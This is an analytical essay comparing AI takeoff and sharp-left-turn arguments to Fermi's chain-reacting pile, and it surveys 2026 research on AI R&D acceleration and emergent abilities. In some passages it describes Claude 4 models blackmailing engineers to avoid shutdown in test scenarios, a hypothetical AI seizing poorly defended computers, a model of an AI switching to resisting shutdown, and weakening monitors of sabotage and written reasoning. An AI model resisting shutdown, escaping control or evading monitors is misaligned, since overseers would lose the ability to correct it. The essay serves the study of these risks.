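Without the delayed neutrons, the pile's multiplication factor would have been 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994. The prompt neutrons, those released immediately, could not sustain the reaction alone, so its growth had to wait for the delayed ones. The delayed neutrons no longer limit growth this way once k × 0.9935 reaches 1, at k ≈ 1.0065. Physicists call a pile beyond that point prompt critical. At k = 1.01, the prompt factor is about 1.0034, and the number of neutrons doubles five times a second. At that rate, nobody could have pushed a rod back in by hand in time. The pile would have overheated and probably wrecked itself, although it could not have exploded like a bomb.

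Fermi's pile had two thresholds, less than one per cent apart. Growth became self-sustaining at the first but stayed slow enough for people to manage until the second, beyond which it would have been dangerously fast.

### Yudkowsky's argument

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* uses the pile to show how a regular cycle can produce a discontinuity. The same process repeats in every generation, yet there is "one hell of a big difference" between a k of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006. Yudkowsky adds that students in Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

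Eight days later, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he applied the idea to AI. Suppose that programmers improve a system at a constant rate, so that its ability y grows as y = mt. If the system's ability then goes into improving the system, the equation becomes

dy/dt = my,

and growth is exponential. Yudkowsky did not insist on this particular equation. His claim was that a closed loop should either peter out or "go FOOM", his word for an extremely fast takeoff. A takeoff at a pace humans could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

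Yudkowsky also described how a system could cross the threshold without getting any smarter. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Its methods stay the same, but each improvement now runs on far more hardware and so leads to more further improvements than before. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which can raise k above 1 without changing how neutrons split atoms.

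One reader replied that m in the equation can have any value, so there is no line between slow growth and fast. This is true of the equation, and the reaction in Fermi's pile did grow without petering out or exploding. But the growth was manageable only between k = 1 and k = 1.0065, and the pile stayed in that range because people who understood the reaction deliberately controlled the rods. The example therefore gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that a gentle takeoff is a narrow target. It also shows that people can hit a narrow target if they know where it is.

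Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes what different values of k might mean for AI. If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". He illustrates this with logarithmic returns, where investing an amount of work w returns log(w). With w = 1,000, the first round returns about 6.908, and reinvesting that raises the return only to 6.915, so further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, which has long been roughly exponential, and people have some time to react. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

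An intelligence explosion corresponds to a prompt k well above 1. An AI that rewrites its own software or rents more computers can benefit almost immediately, so software improvements are like prompt neutrons. Slow physical investment, such as building a chip factory, is like the delayed ones. Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns could be high comes from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more selection, later stages should have taken ten times as long as earlier ones, but they did not. He also notes that humans have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to build larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could do something equivalent.

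Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy and uses the pile only as a simple process to start from. He points out that neutrons can split one uranium atom after another in the same way, but a programmer cannot make the same improvement twice to the same line of code. He adds that a capable AI might work around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out.

### A predicted threshold and the people it surprised

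The best-known analogy for a sudden jump in AI is thus a case of successful prediction. A reader objected under the 2008 essay that Fermi had used a powerful model to predict that something would happen between two particular layers, while Yudkowsky seemed to draw the opposite lesson, that models based on past experience could fail without warning. Another reader replied that Hanson's forecasts were no closer to Fermi's, because Hanson was fitting a rough line through a few historical episodes and Fermi had a precise mechanism.

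Yudkowsky largely accepts that AI has no such mechanism yet. In *Hard Takeoff* he doubts that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively, and in 2013 he writes that nobody understands the space of cognitive algorithms the way Fermi understood neutrons. He hopes only to answer coarser questions, such as whether self-improvement can go critical at all. The pile therefore supports only the claim that a threshold of this kind is possible. It is not evidence that AI has one, or that a threshold in AI would surprise its developers.

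Those who stress surprise can fairly reply that the successful prediction came very late. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Early in 1939, just after the discovery of fission, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent. Within weeks, teams in Paris and New York had measured around two or more neutrons released per fission, which made a chain reaction look feasible. Even then, Fermi's first test pile in 1941 implied a k of only about 0.87 for a pile of unlimited size, and the team had to obtain purer graphite and uranium. In Germany, a mistaken measurement suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, which helped steer the project towards heavy water.

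Physicists who had been badly wrong before the key measurements could afterwards predict the layer at which the pile would become critical. The project was secret, so most people never saw this evidence and first heard of the project when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. A transition can therefore surprise people without access to the measurements even when those with access can predict it.

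The history of technology gives a rough idea of how common large jumps are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined nearly forty technological trends and published its results in 2020. It found ten solid cases of an event that delivered at least a century of progress at once, judged by the earlier trend. That is about one trend in four, which is probably too high for technology in general because the group deliberately looked for trends in which a jump seemed likely.

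Few of the ten cases involved a physical threshold. The Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge made the list because they were much bigger than their predecessors. The first transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile replaced one means of crossing an ocean with another. Nuclear weapons do depend on a threshold, because they need a k well above 1. The only other case closely connected to phase transitions is a cuprate superconductor that raised the record temperature in 1987, but that jump came from trying a new material, not from a control parameter crossing a critical value. A large jump in technology is therefore only weak evidence of a critical point, and someone can expect a jump in AI without assuming one.

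### What corresponds to k in AI research

Economists who study whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration use a quantity similar to k. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if AI systems did all AI development while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from better software.

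A standard growth model shows what the outcome depends on. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is

g = constant × E^λ / A^β.

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. If a fixed stock of chips runs AI researchers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers. E is then proportional to A, and g is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

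Software with r below 1 continues to improve, though at a declining rate, whereas a neutron chain reaction with k below 1 dies out. At r = 1 the software's growth is exponential, as it is in a pile with k above 1, and above r = 1 it is faster than exponential. If λ = 1, each doubling of A takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before when r = 1.2, and about 19 per cent more when r = 0.8. Values of r just above and just below 1 would be hard to tell apart for the first few doublings.

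Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. They conclude that software has probably improved faster, which puts r above 1, but the uncertainty is very large. A follow-up model by Davidson and Tom Houlden used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of about 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 40 per cent less time. Estimates for individual fields also fall on both sides of 1, a little below it for the chess program Stockfish and above it for computer vision. This ninefold range for r is far less precise than Fermi's measurements of k, which could distinguish 0.9994 from 1.0006.

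Past data may also mislead, because a fully automated laboratory would be unlike any that exists. One concern is duplicated work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two teams that discover the same algorithm make no more progress than one team would. Millions of AI researchers would speed up progress only to the extent that they could divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. In the model, heavy duplication means a low value of λ.

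AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which could limit an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' labour can replace computing power. In the basic model, it replaces it fairly easily, so a large increase in AI labour could keep accelerating progress even with a fixed number of chips. A second version, estimated from the same data, accounts for the need to scale up experiments along with the largest models. In that version, labour is a poor substitute, and the shortage of computing power would hold progress back.

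*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes hardware and the rest of the economy in the loop, as well as software. Better software can help design better chips, and a richer economy can pay for more research. The paper derives a condition for explosive growth, which is that the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a similar condition in terms very close to k. Each dollar the economy spends on running AI models must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

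In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automated software research and five per cent automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. The six-year estimate is much less secure than the threshold condition, because it assumes full automation of software research and extends recent trends. But the simulation shows that feedback from all sectors combined can pass the threshold even if software alone would fall short. In Yudkowsky's terms, such a system would be critical without being prompt critical, and the time it takes to build chip factories and power stations would limit its speed.

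### Measurements in 2026

The best direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

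Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure, an index combining scores from many tests, has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this figure substantially uncertain.

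METR was less certain about what had caused the acceleration, but it ruled out faster growth in training compute and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took the assessment as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement might be less than a year away. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published later in November, is further evidence that progress has sped up.

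A doubling of speed does not show that AI research has passed its critical point. A pile with k = 0.5 also doubles the output of its source, since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and then levels off. Human researchers correspond to the source, and AI could amplify their work considerably without being able to sustain progress alone. A single estimate between 1.1 and 2.9 is too imprecise to extrapolate from. METR would need to measure the speed-up repeatedly as AI takes over more of the work, much as Fermi's team took readings layer by layer. If the speed-up grows by more with each further step in automation, the threshold is probably getting closer.

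The share of work that AI does has risen fast. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published by GovAI in September 2026, cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. The paper's more than twenty signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all of whom wrote in a personal capacity (Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*). The paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. A single developer might then be able to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

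*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes a warning that years of progress could shrink to months or less. The researchers behind the warning do not regard this as certain, and the article lists obstacles they name, including diminishing returns, limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate and long training runs. Diminishing returns lower the multiplication factor and could keep it below the threshold. Long training runs mostly lengthen each generation, as delayed neutrons do, so they would slow an explosion without preventing it. IFP, an American think tank, similarly concludes in a 2026 review that there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but that much less is known about how far this would accelerate AI's capabilities.

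Several of the paper's proposals resemble the equipment around Fermi's pile. Auditors inside the leading companies and regular reports on the pace of progress would serve as the neutron counters. A speed limit on the growth of capabilities and a way to shut down high-stakes experiments would serve as the control rods. The paper warns that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close", so these measures would have to be in place beforehand.

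Outsiders can currently see only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for the automation of research, and the company's August 2026 risk report treated its models as below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

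## The sharp left turn

In his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts that an AI's abilities will at some point start to generalise, meaning that they will work well in situations far outside its training. He expects that its alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its developers intended, will not generalise with them. He calls this the "sharp left turn". AI speeding up its own development, the source of danger in the chain-reaction argument, could cause this turn but is not necessary, since humans are far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

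### Soares's argument

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. He thinks the AI probably wouldn't need specific training for its most impressive feats, and points out that humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection against bad rocket engineers.

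Soares cites the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that such generality can arrive abruptly. Natural selection worked continuously, but only humans reshape the world, and their machines let them far outperform every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He uses this to answer people who expect more gradual progress, in which a government or large organisation would already have a slightly weaker AI and could stop any single system from taking control of the future.

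The central step is Soares's reason for thinking that abilities generalise further than alignment. Many different training tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, much as the same arithmetic applies to anything one counts. Soares therefore describes good capabilities as an "attractor well", after the mathematical term for a state that nearby states move towards. But this well has a "free parameter", which is the goal that the AI uses its abilities to pursue. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so becoming more capable does not pull an AI towards the goal its developers wanted. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument that training can correct a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, whereas a goal that fits every training case and diverges elsewhere produces no error during training.

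Soares again takes his example from evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left many descendants, and they evolved hunger and a liking for sex because these helped them reproduce. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not make it their overriding goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it.

He also expects that an AI's growing capabilities will damage whatever alignment it already has. In his illustration, a company called OpenMind trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives stated in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, and answer moral dilemmas correctly, so the company decides that alignment is easy. When one system then takes the sharp left turn, its training against wishful thinking carries over because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere. Its training to accept shutdown stops working because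 a capable planner can work out that shutdown would make it less able to achieve almost any goal.

If Soares is right, good results before the turn are little evidence of safety. He admits that sceptics will therefore probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI reaching certain levels of capability without a turn, but he does not specify the levels. This makes the argument weak as a forecast, because developers have nothing to measure to judge how close they are to the turn.

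An attractor does not by itself make the turn sharp, either. A ball rolls quickly to the bottom of a steep bowl but slowly to the bottom of a shallow one full of honey. A sudden change would require a steep stretch, or a barrier that holds the system back for a while, as in supercooled water. Soares argues that there is an attractor, but not that there is a steep stretch or a barrier.

The comparison with chimpanzees also depends on the timescale. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and nobody flew until 1783. The change was abrupt for natural selection, which takes many generations to adjust a species, but people watching each generation would have had about twelve thousand generations to notice it.

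### Required and optional claims

In August 2022 four DeepMind researchers broke the argument into separate claims. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, list three that the threat model requires:

- Claim 1: an AI's capabilities will generalise to many domains for which nobody specifically trained it.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
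- Claim 3: humans will be unable to intervene, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice but cannot make enough progress on alignment.

The threat model also includes two optional claims. Claim 1a is that capabilities in different domains will all generalise at the same time. Claim 1b is that capabilities will generalise in a "discrete phase transition" rather than continuously. Either would make the situation more dangerous, but the threat model does not depend on them.

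The phase transition therefore matters less to the argument than the name "sharp left turn" suggests. It supports claim 3 in one way, since people may miss a very fast change. But claim 3 could also be true without any jump, because alignment research is slower than the growth of capabilities. Krakovna later described the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat model that keeps claims 1 and 3, drops 1a and 1b, and probably needs only a weaker form of claim 2.

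### Mechanisms for a rapid change

The main mechanism Krakovna and colleagues offer for claim 1b is a capability overhang. An AI improves steadily at many skills, but one missing skill holds back its performance in many domains. When it gains that skill, its other skills become much more useful. The missing skill might be situational awareness, which is an AI's knowledge of its place in the world and of how its training and deployment work. The AI could use this knowledge in its plans.

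Suppose that a task has ten steps, each requiring a different skill, and that an AI gets each of the first nine right 95 per cent of the time. If it gets the tenth right with probability q, it completes the whole task with probability

0.95⁹ × q ≈ 0.63q.

Success therefore rises in proportion to q. If the AI picks up the missing skill gradually over two years, its success on every task of this kind also grows over those years. An overhang can explain why many abilities improve together, as in claim 1a, but they improve suddenly only if the AI picks up the missing skill suddenly.

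The missing piece may also come from outside. Krakovna and colleagues compare this to few-shot prompting, in which a model performs a task it had seemed unable to do once a user shows it a few worked examples. Supercooled water is a partial analogy, since a tap on the bottle also triggers a change that was already favoured. But the ice spreads and stays, while the effect of a prompt normally ends with the conversation. To make the change last, the AI would have to save the prompt or pass it on to other copies of itself. Alignment methods that adjust a model's parameters would help little, because the change would happen without further training.

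Memory comes closer to a critical point in the strict sense. If developers let an AI keep notes, its knowledge can grow while its parameters stay fixed, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest that it might reach a critical point beyond which alignment schemes stop working. (Withholding memory may not prevent this, because an AI's outputs can affect the world and return to it later as inputs.) A simple model shows where such a point could come from. In each round of work, let the AI retain a share r of its useful knowledge K, discover an amount b from scratch, and discover a further aK by building on what it already knows. Then

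K(next) = (r + a)K + b.

This has the same form as the equation for Fermi's pile, with r + a in place of k. If r = 0.9 and a = 0.05, knowledge levels off at 20b. If a = 0.09, it levels off at 100b, and if a = 0.11, it never levels off and eventually doubles every 70 rounds. The control parameter is r + a, and the threshold is 1. Growth just above the threshold is slow, so somebody tracking the notes would have time to react. The AI's alignment would not change at the threshold itself. Problems would arise later, when its accumulated knowledge had taken it into situations where nobody had tested it.

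Krakovna and colleagues also suggest that some input, such as an explanation of how to reason step by step, might give a model a faster mode of thinking. The same computing power would then produce a week's worth of thought instead of a day's. A physicist would not call this sevenfold increase a phase transition, because nothing in the description grows towards infinity. But it would still exceed the margin of a safety method designed to handle only twice as much thinking.

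Finally, a general learning method might form inside the network during training and replace a collection of narrow rules of thumb. This could resemble a first-order transition if the two solutions compete and mixtures of them are unstable. Researchers can look for this mechanism in small networks more easily than the others.

### If abilities grow smoothly

A safety method can stop working even if abilities never jump. Suppose that human reviewers check an AI's code for sabotage. Let A be the AI's skill at hiding it, and let A* be the level of skill at which the reviewers catch half of all attempts. One simple model of their success is

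P(caught) = 1/(1 + exp((A − A*)/w)),

where w sets how gradually the method fails. The share of attempts that the reviewers catch falls from 90 to 10 per cent as A rises by about 4.4w. If A grows at a steady rate v, this takes a time of 4.4w/v. Faster progress shortens that time in proportion, so a doubling of the pace, such as METR estimated at Anthropic, would turn a year's decline into six months. A team that tested the method once a year might see it go from nearly always working to nearly always failing.

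Developers look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This safety method may already be gradually becoming less effective, because it can catch less when models do more of their thinking internally. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI similarly found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

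An AI's behaviour can also change abruptly while its abilities grow smoothly. Suppose a misaligned AI gains c by cooperating, V by successfully resisting shutdown, and nothing if it resists and fails. If its chance of success is p, resisting has the higher expected payoff once pV is greater than c. A small increase in p that takes it past c/V therefore switches the AI from cooperating to resisting.

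Smooth growth weakens some of Soares's argument. If the leading AI is only slightly ahead of its rivals, other organisations have a better chance of containing it. Developers would also have intermediate systems in which alignment methods fail visibly but not yet disastrously. But his reason for expecting abilities to generalise further than alignment still applies, because gaining abilities slowly doesn't constrain an AI's goals any more than gaining them quickly.

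### Whether evolution is a good guide

Soares relies heavily on human evolution. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humanity's jump had causes specific to evolution. In Pope's account, what animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. If humans pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Pope therefore sees no need for a sudden improvement in the brain. He argues that brains had been improving smoothly, and that culture let people preserve learning that had previously been lost.

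According to Pope, AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, not into millions of small ones that they then delete. To repeat what happened in evolution, they would have to create a learning process whose objective did not include human values, give it about a billion times the resources of the process meant to shape it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to fitting cars with landmines as hubcaps, from which other carmakers could learn only not to do the same.

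In a 2023 response to Pope, Zvi Mowshowitz called this quite a leap, because being able to explain one development does not make evolution irrelevant to every argument about AI. The same standard would rule out most historical comparisons. Pope also draws the line between humans and other animals too sharply. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their elders, so culture existed before humans did. The difference is that human knowledge accumulates. The equation for an AI's notes also describes this accumulation, with generations in place of rounds. On that reading, the human turn had a control parameter that Pope partly identified. His argument is a strong reason not to expect an equally large jump in AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that a threshold exists.

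Pope accepts that AI could still take off quickly, either because AI systems do AI research or because they seek out their own training data. He expects alignment methods to mostly keep working in either case. He lists eight such methods and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expects ordinary engineering to fix any interference between them. The main exception is methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. Pope proposes picking random pairs from the two lists and testing whether the advance makes the alignment method less effective. This would test claim 2 far more directly than any comparison with prehistory. However, most of his eleven advances are technical refinements, such as lower-precision arithmetic, which are very different from the change Soares fears.

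### Learning without supervision

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, Steven Byrnes (2025) tries to identify what that change would be. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. Byrnes explains this by saying that people generate ideas, keep the ones that make sense and build on them. He thinks Pope considers only how ideas are generated and passed on.

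Byrnes thought the AI models available when he wrote could not do all this by themselves to any significant degree. For example, a model might notice a mistake during a conversation but could not correct its permanent knowledge. He added that AI had not yet autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture, though it has since done so. He is more concerned, however, with fields such as law, business and military strategy, where people have to judge ideas without anything like the programs that check mathematical proofs.

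Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the transition to open-ended autonomous learning, which he distinguishes from an increase in scale. People today have basically the same brains as their ancestors 100,000 years ago, yet humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons in that time. A scaling law fitted to training runs could miss a change of this kind, because the learning would happen after training. Byrnes's argument does not require the turn to be sudden. He would bet on it taking longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and he expects people to squander that time.

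He also proposes a closer analogy than evolution, in which a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a learning algorithm and innate drives, such as a taste for sugar, and confirms that they reproduce about as successfully as they can in Africa. When she returns in 2025, people still have the drives but satisfy them with ice cream and video games, and they use contraception. AI developers are in Ev's position when they choose how to reward a system during training. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that human evolution turned out reasonably well, since people still have children and have not gone extinct. Byrnes replies that nobody can say whether Ev would be pleased, because she is fictional and her ultimate goal is unspecified. But he says she would certainly be surprised, and he expects AI developers to be surprised in the same way.

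Contrary to Soares, Beren Millidge and Pope argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities. In Byrnes's summary, their case is that it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to bring it about. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows that he strongly opposes making one. If an AI can learn human preferences at all, it can learn preferences about things that nobody can do yet, and these could still guide it when it is much more capable than it is now.

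Byrnes reconciles the two positions partly by asking how closely people supervise the AI. If people take part in every step, they can give feedback on each new option, and the optimists have a good case. If the AI makes one discovery after another on its own, it will encounter options that nobody considered during training, and it may lose its motivation to be helpful even if it still understands what people want. Optimists reply that developers, unlike Ev, can inspect a system's internal workings and intervene while it runs. Byrnes takes this reply seriously but leans pessimistic because he expects people to build AI that learns with little supervision.

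### Alignment training in 2026

Experiments on existing models can test part of claim 2 by checking whether alignment training in one kind of situation carries over to another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid shutdown. They attribute the behavior largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. That training had been enough when people mainly chatted with the models, but not when the models used software tools to act on their own. The alignment method failed because the models were used in a new kind of situation, as claim 2 predicts, but there was no sign of a phase transition.

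The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in dilemmas much like those in the test, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a dataset nearly three times as large brought it to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases so close to the test can hide misalignment without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

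A less similar dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, did better. With 3 million tokens, it matched the test result of the 85-million-token set, and the model trained on it also had the best overall score in a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

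*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents used at an earlier stage of training. This partly supports Soares's idea of a free parameter, since the same examples of good behaviour were compatible with more than one set of values. It also suggests that developers can influence that parameter.

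Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the more encouraging results of Kutasov and colleagues, because they chose to highlight techniques that had generalised surprisingly well.

These experiments mostly vary the situation and keep the model's abilities about the same, but Soares's claim is about what happens when abilities rise. A closer test would apply one alignment method to a series of increasingly capable models and measure how each behaves in unfamiliar situations. Even good results would not reassure everyone. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

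### Seeing a turn coming

How much researchers can learn in advance depends on how capable AI is when alignment first fails. *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* argues that a first failure in weak systems would give people experience with models that look aligned and then stop being aligned as they grow. A first failure near human level would be more dangerous, because nobody could have studied the problem beforehand. The post therefore proposes putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failure. The blackmail scenarios, which do something similar, exposed a gap in Anthropic's training while the consequences were still fictional.

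Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued in 2022 that researchers may be able to predict sharp left turns if they choose the right measurements. When an ability appears suddenly in test scores, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer may have been rising gradually. For example, if this probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model has improved a thousandfold but still fails almost every time. Researchers who track the probability can see this improvement long before it affects the scores.

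This would help with claim 1b, but only for abilities that someone has thought to measure. It would help less with claim 2, because Soares expects measures of alignment to keep improving until the turn, so a smooth upward curve would not reassure him. The suggestion about abilities is easier to check because researchers have given the same tests to language models of many sizes.

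## Abilities said to emerge as language models grow

Developers often train the same kind of language model in several sizes. Around 2020, they began to find tests on which all the smaller versions scored near zero and the largest scored much higher. By mid-2022, researchers had named this pattern with a term from physics and were citing it in arguments about AI risk.

### How the word entered AI safety

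In January 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began a series of essays, *More Is Different for AI*, named after Anderson's essay. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) used "emergence" for any qualitative change caused by an increase in quantity and "phase transition" only for the sharp ones. Its first example was the nuclear reaction in uranium, but some of the others were gradual. For instance, nearly everyone in a small population once had to farm or hunt, but people could specialise as populations grew larger and denser.

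Steinhardt then listed changes of this kind in AI, with approximate dates. Around 1995, cheap storage made it practical for programs to learn from large amounts of data. Around 2015, faster computers made it practical to train deep networks. In 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do that. Steinhardt added a fourth change from 2021 and concluded that trends in AI would break more and more often. If so, forecasting AI only by extending trends is unreliable, because one of those trends is toward more frequent breaks.

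The evidence for this was thin, as Steinhardt partly acknowledged when he warned that his list probably suffered from selection bias. He also applied his own definition loosely when he called all four changes phase transitions. The first was not very sharp, since the price of a gigabyte of storage took most of the 1980s to fall from over $100,000 to about $9,000. A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, he proposed thought experiments as another guide to systems that nobody has built yet.

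The next month, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's overall loss falls predictably with scale, while its performance on a particular task can change abruptly. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Their best-known example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher models followed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and the one with 280 billion scored 60 per cent.

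*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, June 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. Most later papers start from this definition. The paper lists dozens of examples, such as unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and benefiting from step-by-step reasoning. The horizontal axis of its graphs is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA at about 10²³.

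Wei and colleagues added that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". They also described a phase transition as a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. Steinhardt had required only that the change be sharp, so within six months the term had also come to mean that the change was unforeseen.

Physics does not support this addition. In a random network, the giant cluster's share of the nodes stays at zero until a threshold that can be calculated in advance. Similarly, flat test scores are a poor basis for extrapolation, but some other measurement might still have given warning.

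Wei and colleagues describe one case in which experts misjudged what scale would do. The Word in Context test checks whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason, and proposed trying a different design at a similar size. Google then trained PaLM with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much compute, and PaLM scored above chance.

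### Whether the scoring creates the jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that the answer to a sum has ten digits, that a model gets each digit right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. If the test gives credit only when every digit is right, the expected score is

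p¹⁰.

When p is 0.80, the score is about 0.11. It rises to 0.35 when p is 0.90, to 0.60 at 0.95 and to 0.90 at 0.99, while the average number of correct digits rises only from 8 to 9.9 out of ten. A model that already gets most digits right and improves slightly therefore appears to go from failing to reliable when only fully correct answers are counted.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.5, a model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. It then seems unable to do the task at all, even though it gets half the digits right.

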